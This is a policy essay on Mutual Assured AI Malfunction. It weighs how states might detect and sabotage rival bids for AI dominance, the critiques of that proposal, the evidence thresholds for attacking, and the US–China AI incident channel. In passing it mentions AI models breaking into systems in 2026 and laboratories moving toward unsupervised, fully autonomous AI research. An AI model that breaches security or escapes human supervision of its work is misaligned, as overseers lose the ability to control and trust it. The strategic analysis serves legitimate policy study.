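Most of the stronger signs in the American and Chinese cases would raise an analyst's estimate of the probability of a bid for dominance from 2 per cent to between 9 and 17 per cent. The best-known proposal for how a government should respond to such an estimate is to be ready to sabotage the rival's AI projects. Sabotage might be a reasonable response to a real bid, but it would be disastrous if the rival were only making ordinary progress.

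### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Superintelligence Strategy, a paper published in March 2025, proposed a system in which rivals would respond to any state's "aggressive bid for unilateral AI dominance" with preventive sabotage. Three Americans wrote it: Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They named the system Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack and survive the retaliation.

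The argument is that a state with sole control of superintelligence could invent weapons faster than anyone else, and perhaps defences good enough to stop nuclear retaliation. Its rivals would realise this and watch its progress closely. They would also be in danger if the state lost control of its system. For both reasons, they would disable the project before it was finished, and a state that expected this would not start.

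The second step, that rivals will see the danger in time, is uncertain. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), puts the probability of the first premise in its own version of the argument at about 70 per cent. It predicts that China's awareness of AI will grow, but says the Chinese establishment may still find talk of decisive strategic advantage too speculative.

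Sabotage could range from secretly corrupting a training run to destroying a data centre. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that frontier laboratories are easy targets because their data centres are too large and hot to bury easily, their security is lax, and a powerful state could block their supply of advanced chips for months or years. They acknowledge that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is only partly like nuclear deterrence. Nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM relies on acting first, which they compare to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

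The proposal also includes measures to keep sabotage from turning into war. States would discuss which activities they would not tolerate, and respond in steps, starting with mild interference. They would build data centres away from cities and avoid fortifying them. Eventually they would agree on inspections.

### How to recognise a dangerous project

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recognise that states must distinguish destabilising projects from acceptable ones to avoid destroying a data centre that only runs a chatbot. In their account, states would monitor each other's computing power, chips and data centres, and the professional activities of AI scientists. Later, states could also verify where chips are and carry out AI-assisted inspections.

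The clearest red line in the proposal is "intelligence recursion", which Hendrycks and Khoja define as fully autonomous AI research and development. They say disruption would clearly be justified if a rival state had a huge fleet of AI systems building the next generation of AI by themselves.

Outsiders would have trouble seeing a laboratory cross that line. They know only from Anthropic that people still supervise Claude's research there. If the supervisors stopped checking the work, the data centres would look the same and draw about as much power.

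Crossing the red line is also weak evidence of what a government intends. Hendrycks and Khoja observe that most frontier companies are planning for recursion. A company would cross the line to beat its competitors whether or not its government sought dominance, so the crossing has a likelihood ratio near one as evidence of a state's bid for dominance. They would reply that intent hardly matters, because no state could trust a rival with superintelligence. Russia, they say, would not be reassured by an American promise to use it peacefully.

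This is a coherent position, but it changes the proposal. A state that sabotages any sufficiently advanced project, whatever its purpose, would be attacking ordinary progress that had gone far enough to frighten it, as well as aggressive bids. Its analysts would have an easier task, since they would need to establish only what a laboratory was doing and not why. But they would still need evidence from inside the laboratory.

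### DeepSeek and the limits of counting chips

The most detailed criticism of this kind of monitoring appeared in August 2025 in AI Frontiers, an online magazine that Hendrycks edits. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, Jason Ross Arnold argues that rivals would often misjudge each other's progress. They might miss a real advance or mistake normal activity for a threat. For example, American analysts might see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it was racing ahead, when it was preparing a national cloud computing service.

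Arnold's main example of a missed advance is R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek built it with much less money and infrastructure than American companies used for comparable models. Its developers partly credited better algorithms. Share prices fell sharply, and senior officials from the Biden and Trump administrations said the model had surprised them.

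An analyst who estimated China's abilities from its chip supply would have placed DeepSeek further behind than it was, because a chip count misses improvements in how developers use the chips. Arnold therefore wants analysts to follow new algorithms, model designs and ways of learning from less data, along with talent and energy. This is sensible, but algorithms are much harder to observe than buildings.

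R1 was an advance that took analysts by surprise, but it was not a bid for dominance. It roughly matched a model that OpenAI had already released, and DeepSeek let anyone download it. Analysts could partly have foreseen it, because DeepSeek had shown a preview in November 2024 and described the underlying model in a paper that December. Analysts who read the company's papers had better warning than those who counted its chips. A laboratory working on a secret bid would publish neither a preview nor a paper, so it could cause a much greater surprise.

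The reaction to R1 is also a reason for caution about sabotage. In *A Cold War Model for AI*, Hendrycks and Schmidt (2025) wrote that its release signalled a dangerous inflection point in the global AI race. A government that treated such a surprise as grounds for sabotage would have attacked a company that was releasing its work for free.

### Speed, dispersal and spying

Arnold also doubts that states would have time to act. MAIM assumes a period in which a rival's project is visibly dangerous but not yet finished. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has described a "fast takeoff" to superintelligence that takes minutes, hours or days, and no intelligence service could collect evidence, agree on what it meant and respond that quickly. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections give months to years between recursion and superintelligence.

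Nobody knows whether an AI takeoff would be fast or slow, but fear of a fast one could do harm even if it never happened. In 1983 the KGB wanted to detect the earliest preparations for an attack, when the evidence was weakest, because the Pershing missiles had such a short flight time. A government that expected to have only days to respond to a takeoff would be tempted to act on similarly early signs.

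Watching would also take many people. According to AI Frontiers, a dozen or more American laboratories are developing frontier models, some at several sites, and there are others in Europe. China would probably find watching easier because security at American laboratories is poor. Chinese laboratories are harder to penetrate, though the models they release openly reveal a good deal. The country that could see less would have to act on weaker evidence or accept a greater risk of missing something.

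Spying on a laboratory could itself start a crisis. An intruder who can find out how good a model is can probably also steal it, and the laboratory cannot tell which the intruder intends. The watched state would become more secretive, and might spread false information to make its programme look less advanced. Its rival would then have less reliable evidence and more reason to be suspicious.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility and sudden advances would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They are right that the uncertainty would exist anyway. But a government that has promised to sabotage a rival on suspicion may attack because of a mistake that could otherwise have lasted for years without much harm.

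### RAND's objections

Eight days after the paper appeared, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) criticised it in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, written for the RAND Corporation. Mazarr restated and extended their case in a later essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He argues that the threat is not credible, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. This is a strong objection to a plan to destroy a whole industry, but a weaker one to a plan to delay one project, because a cyberattack on a single training run would not require missiles.

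The RAND group also doubts that the threat would deter anyone. A state that gives up its project to avoid sabotage loses about as much as it would if the project were sabotaged, so it may as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that rivals can threaten only the riskiest methods, such as recursion, and leave safer ones alone. A state would then have something to gain by holding back. They add that a state determined to go ahead would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down.

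Other critics focus on where the red line lies. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), tests the proposal against established conditions for deterrence, including a clearly communicated red line, and concludes that MAIM in its current form doesn't meet them. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argue that the nuclear comparison fails partly because retaliation would be less reliable and attackers harder to identify. Hendrycks and Khoja think a vague line can still deter. American generals have suggested that a destructive enough cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no rival has tested that threat.

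Vagueness may work when the forbidden act is obvious, such as shutting down another country's power grid. But a state might not know that its rivals consider its latest research too autonomous, particularly if a private company did the research. Rehman and colleagues feared that each side would watch the other with near-paranoid intensity, and warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

The sharpest disagreement is over whether protecting AI infrastructure signals aggression or helps keep the peace. Hendrycks and Khoja say that if a state fortifies its AI development and ignores demands for transparency, its rivals will have ample confirmation of hostile intent. Mazarr recommends that the United States hide, disperse and fortify its AI infrastructure so that nobody is tempted to strike it. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting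 Stability*, also recommend making AI infrastructure more resilient.

Mazarr's argument is the stronger one on warning. Fortified data centres were already a poor indicator of a bid for dominance. Once a rival announces that it may sabotage AI projects, nearly every sensible state will fortify its own, which removes what little value the indicator had. A refusal to negotiate would add some evidence, but a state may also refuse because it does not want to reward threats.

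### When to act

The dispute is partly about how much evidence a government needs before it attacks, and a simple calculation can make that explicit. Suppose the probability of a bid is *p*. The government suffers one loss if it attacks when there is no bid (a false alarm) and another if it holds back when there is one (a missed warning). For simplicity, assume it loses nothing when it judges correctly.

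The expected cost of attacking is then (1 − *p*) times the cost of a false alarm, and the expected cost of holding back is *p* times the cost of a missed warning. Attacking is the better choice when holding back has the higher expected cost, which rearranges to:

**act if *p* > cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed warning)**

If a missed warning does nine times as much harm as a false alarm, the threshold for acting is a 10 per cent probability that the rival is guilty. A government could then rationally attack a rival that it thought was 89 per cent likely to be innocent.

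The simple calculation makes attacking look better than it is because it assumes that sabotage always works. If sabotage stops a real bid only half the time, the expected benefit of attacking one is halved, and the threshold for attacking rises to 18 per cent. Retaliation for a justified attack would raise the threshold further. The calculation also leaves out the option of waiting for more evidence, which is valuable if danger builds gradually, as Mazarr expects, but nearly worthless in a fast takeoff.

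How likely a bid must be before a government acts depends on the response. Asking a rival for an explanation does almost no harm if there is no bid, so it makes sense even when the chance of one is 2 per cent. Bombing the data centres of a nuclear power could start a war as bad as the domination it was meant to prevent. If the two are equally bad, the threshold for bombing is a 50 per cent chance of a bid. This is a good argument for the graduated steps in MAIM, which let a government take mild measures on weak evidence and keep the drastic ones for strong evidence.

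However, the mild steps are riskier than they look. A state making a bid for dominance would want to slow its rivals, and could do so by sabotaging their training runs. The victim of a "defensive" cyberattack would therefore have reason to think it more likely that the attacker was making such a bid.

### How weak signs could lead to an attack

Several signs in the earlier cases raise the estimate to about 9 per cent, just below a threshold of 10. If the analyst had put the chance of seeing such a sign without a bid at 0.08 instead of 0.1, the estimate would be 11 per cent, enough to justify an attack under the rule. Nobody can estimate such probabilities to within two percentage points.

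Double counting would do more damage. An analyst in Beijing in the late summer of 2026 might note that American laboratories have withheld a model, tightened security, paused outside tests, moved engineers to security work and restricted their own staff's use of models. If the analyst gives each sign a modest ratio of 1.5 and treats them all as independent, the combined ratio is 7.6, which raises the estimate to 13 per cent, enough to justify sabotage under the rule. In fact the signs were part of a safety response and had closely related causes, chiefly break-ins by the models and the fear of theft, so a careful analyst would have stayed near 2 or 3 per cent.

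How harmful a government thinks each error would be matters just as much. The table sets the harm from a false alarm at 1 and shows how the threshold changes with the harm from a missed warning.

| Cost of a missed warning | Threshold | Likelihood ratio needed, starting from 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 49 |
| 9 | 10% | about 5.4 |
| 19 | 5% | about 2.6 |
| 49 | 2% | 1 (no evidence needed) |
| 99 | 1% | already over the threshold |

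In the last row, the government would attack without seeing any sign, and only strong reassurance would stop it. A leader who believes that losing the race means the end of the country could easily choose such a number. Participants in RAND's Two Moonshots exercise disagreed over much the same question.

Mutual fear would lower the threshold on both sides. AI Frontiers describes a spiral in which each government expects the other to attack if it looks close to superintelligence, and so wants to attack first. Holding back then also risks being attacked. If this roughly doubles the harm from a missed warning, from 9 to 19, the threshold falls to 5 per cent. The rival can make the same calculation, which gives it more reason to strike early.

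### Demonstrating restraint

The watched state can also reduce the danger by making its intentions easier to read. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, examine how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not threaten their survival even if AI gave it the means. They doubt that AI will necessarily provide a decisive strategic advantage, but they think reassurance would serve American interests because a rival that expected such an advantage might start a preventive war.

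Private promises are easy to make, so the United States would need signals that carry some cost. Patell and Guest use a standard division into four kinds, which differ in when a state incurs the cost and whether its later conduct changes the amount.

| Kind of cost | When the state pays | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now, whatever it does later | Mobilising troops | An aggressive state would pay too |
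| Instalment | Later, whatever it does | Maintaining a base abroad | An aggressive state would pay too |
| Tied hands | Later, only if it breaks its promise | A public pledge to respect sovereignty | A dominant state may not care about its reputation |
| Reducible | Now, with a refund if it keeps its promise | Assets held by a third party | The sum may be too small to matter |

The first two examples come from crises in which a state wants to show that it will fight. They work poorly for showing restraint. Suppose that avoiding a preventive war is worth 100 to a peaceful state and 500 to a state planning a bid for dominance, because the second state also gains the chance to dominate. The aggressive state would then make any sacrifice the peaceful one would, so making the sacrifice doesn't show which kind of state it is.

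A penalty makes a difference only if it falls on a state that breaks its word. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep a large number of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If the United States attacked a rival, the host country could seize or destroy the chips. Patell and Guest consider this very unlikely today. An aggressive state might also take the chips back by force, though it would then have to strike two targets at once.

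Two problems affect nearly all such signals. The "power shift" problem is that a penalty that looks heavy now may be trivial to a state that AI has made far richer and stronger. The "type shift" problem is that intentions change, so a signal that accurately shows what a government wants in 2026 may be a poor guide to what it will want after it has won. Voters may choose a different president, or a president who meant well may be tempted once domination becomes easy.

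Foreclosure guarantees would avoid both problems by making domination impossible. For example, developers could build models that lack the dangerous abilities or that refuse to use them even on a government's orders. Patell and Guest acknowledge several difficulties. Nobody can yet make a model refuse reliably, and a rival would have to be sure that no secret model existed elsewhere. An apparently harmless model might still invent something that others could turn into a weapon, or help build a successor without the restrictions.

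Some of the other proposed measures are more practical. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how their models should behave. Congress could require presidents to consult it before using force, and close the exceptions that let them delay reporting covert operations to it. Foreign analysts can read such laws, although a president may ignore them. These measures can also alarm other countries, because a new rule on secret AI weapons might suggest that the weapons are nearly ready.

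Patell and Guest think restraint is more feasible if rivals are uncertain whether a decisive advantage is possible, who will get it and how the winner would use it. The United States would then only have to keep its rivals' estimates of the chance that it is bidding for dominance below the level at which they would attack, rather than prove its innocence. In the example of the analyst in Beijing, a reassuring sign with a likelihood ratio of 0.25 would lower the mistaken estimate from 13 per cent to about 4 per cent.

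### What a state making a bid would refuse

Willingness to spend money is a poor test of a state's intentions, because a state making a bid for dominance would gladly spend it to avoid an attack. Such a state needs secrecy and the freedom to use its lead. The best signals therefore require a state to give up one of the two, which would hurt an innocent state much less.

| Request | What a state making a bid would lose | Innocent reasons to refuse |
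|---|---|---|
| Publicly promise not to seek dominance | Almost nothing | Few |
| Report serious AI incidents to rivals | Some secrecy about its models | Embarrassment, unrepaired flaws |
| Declare all large data centres | The ability to hide a project | Fear of giving a rival a list of targets |
| Let neutral inspectors see how a laboratory uses its chips | Secrecy about its research | Trade secrets, military work, fear of spies |
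| Keep many chips in another country | Freedom to act without losing them | Sovereignty, fear of theft |

A refusal is informative only if innocent states would usually agree. Suppose 95 per cent of states making a bid would refuse neutral inspectors, but so would 80 per cent of innocent states. A refusal is then only about 1.2 times as likely from a state making a bid as from an innocent one, which barely changes the estimate. Acceptance is a quarter as likely from a state making a bid, so it would cut an estimated 2 per cent chance of a bid to about 0.5 per cent. A demanding request is therefore worth making mainly because a state might accept it.

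To learn something from a refusal, a government has to make the request easier for an innocent state to accept. Inspectors could come from countries that neither side distrusts, check only whether chips are training models or serving customers, and report without revealing methods. The requesting government could open its own laboratories on the same terms. If these changes cut innocent refusals to 20 per cent while 80 per cent of states making a bid still refused, a state making a bid would be four times as likely to refuse as an innocent one, and a refusal would raise the estimate to about 8 per cent.

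A refusal to allow inspection can be misleading, as it was in Iraq. Saddam Hussein obstructed weapons inspectors for years, and many governments concluded that he was hiding something. The Iraq Survey Group later found that he had destroyed his stocks of chemical and biological weapons in 1991 but had wanted to keep Iran unsure. An AI power might likewise refuse inspection because it is behind and does not want its rivals to know.

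Threats of sabotage make states that are not seeking dominance more likely to refuse inspection. No prudent government would give a list of its data centres to a rival that had threatened to disable them in some circumstances. Hendrycks and Khoja expect the threat to push states towards transparency, because inspection would be better for them than a race. This could happen if inspection reliably protected a state from attack, but until it does, the threat gives states a reason to hide their data centres.

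### The US–China channel

The United States and China have started with one of the easier requests. When Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, they agreed to launch a dialogue between their governments on AI, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said at the time that the two sides' main goal was to keep AI models from non-state actors.

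China's commerce ministry said on 24 September that China and the United States had held their first dialogue on AI during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Within two days, the two governments announced a communication channel for AI incidents. They set the next round for November, according to a Reuters report relayed in Slashdot's *China and the US Say They've Agreed to Start Talks About AI* (2026). The American account in Infostart's *Az Egyesült Államok és Kína közvetlen kommunikációs csatornát hoz létre MI-incidensekre* (2026), a Hungarian report, says earlier talks had covered a way for the two governments to notify each other of incidents serious enough to affect national security.

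By 11 November Bessent was saying that the dialogue had begun but that the two countries were still setting up the channel. He also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), an account of his speech by the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

Joining the talks is little evidence of good intentions, since a state making a bid would join too. Patell and Guest regard diplomacy as cheap talk, but think regular meetings can help with the type shift problem, because each side can keep checking whether the other's aims have changed. The two governments can also use the talks to negotiate more demanding commitments.

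The channel could be more useful for preventing false alarms. If it had existed in July 2026, Washington could have told Beijing about the break-in at Hugging Face before OpenAI tightened its controls in August. A Chinese analyst would then have known why OpenAI was tightening them. In November 1983, Moscow received no such message about the extra guards at American bases, so it had to ask its spies about them.

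A report would be most convincing if it revealed something embarrassing that the other side could check but did not already know. Silence is harder to interpret. The American government may learn of an incident late or not at all, because American laboratories are private companies, and either government might keep quiet about a flaw it had not yet fixed. These explanations would become less plausible if outsiders repeatedly discovered serious incidents that a government had known about and not reported.

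### Rating

| Indication | Probability if there is a bid | Probability under the strongest benign explanation | Visibility to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| A state fortifies its data centres after a rival threatens sabotage | High | High (precaution) | High |
| A state refuses broad inspection of its laboratories | High | High (precaution) | High |
| A state repeatedly fails to report serious incidents that it knew about | High | Medium (precaution) | Low |
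| A state ends inspections that it had accepted, with no spying or security breach behind the decision | High | Low (commercial advantage) | High |

With the values used before, if a state ended inspections it had accepted, an estimate of 2 per cent would rise to about 16, above the example's 10 per cent threshold. Even then, a government should first ask for an explanation and offer to replace the inspectors. States also leave agreements over trade disputes or domestic politics, and an innocent state would have reason to accept an offer that let it keep its secrets.
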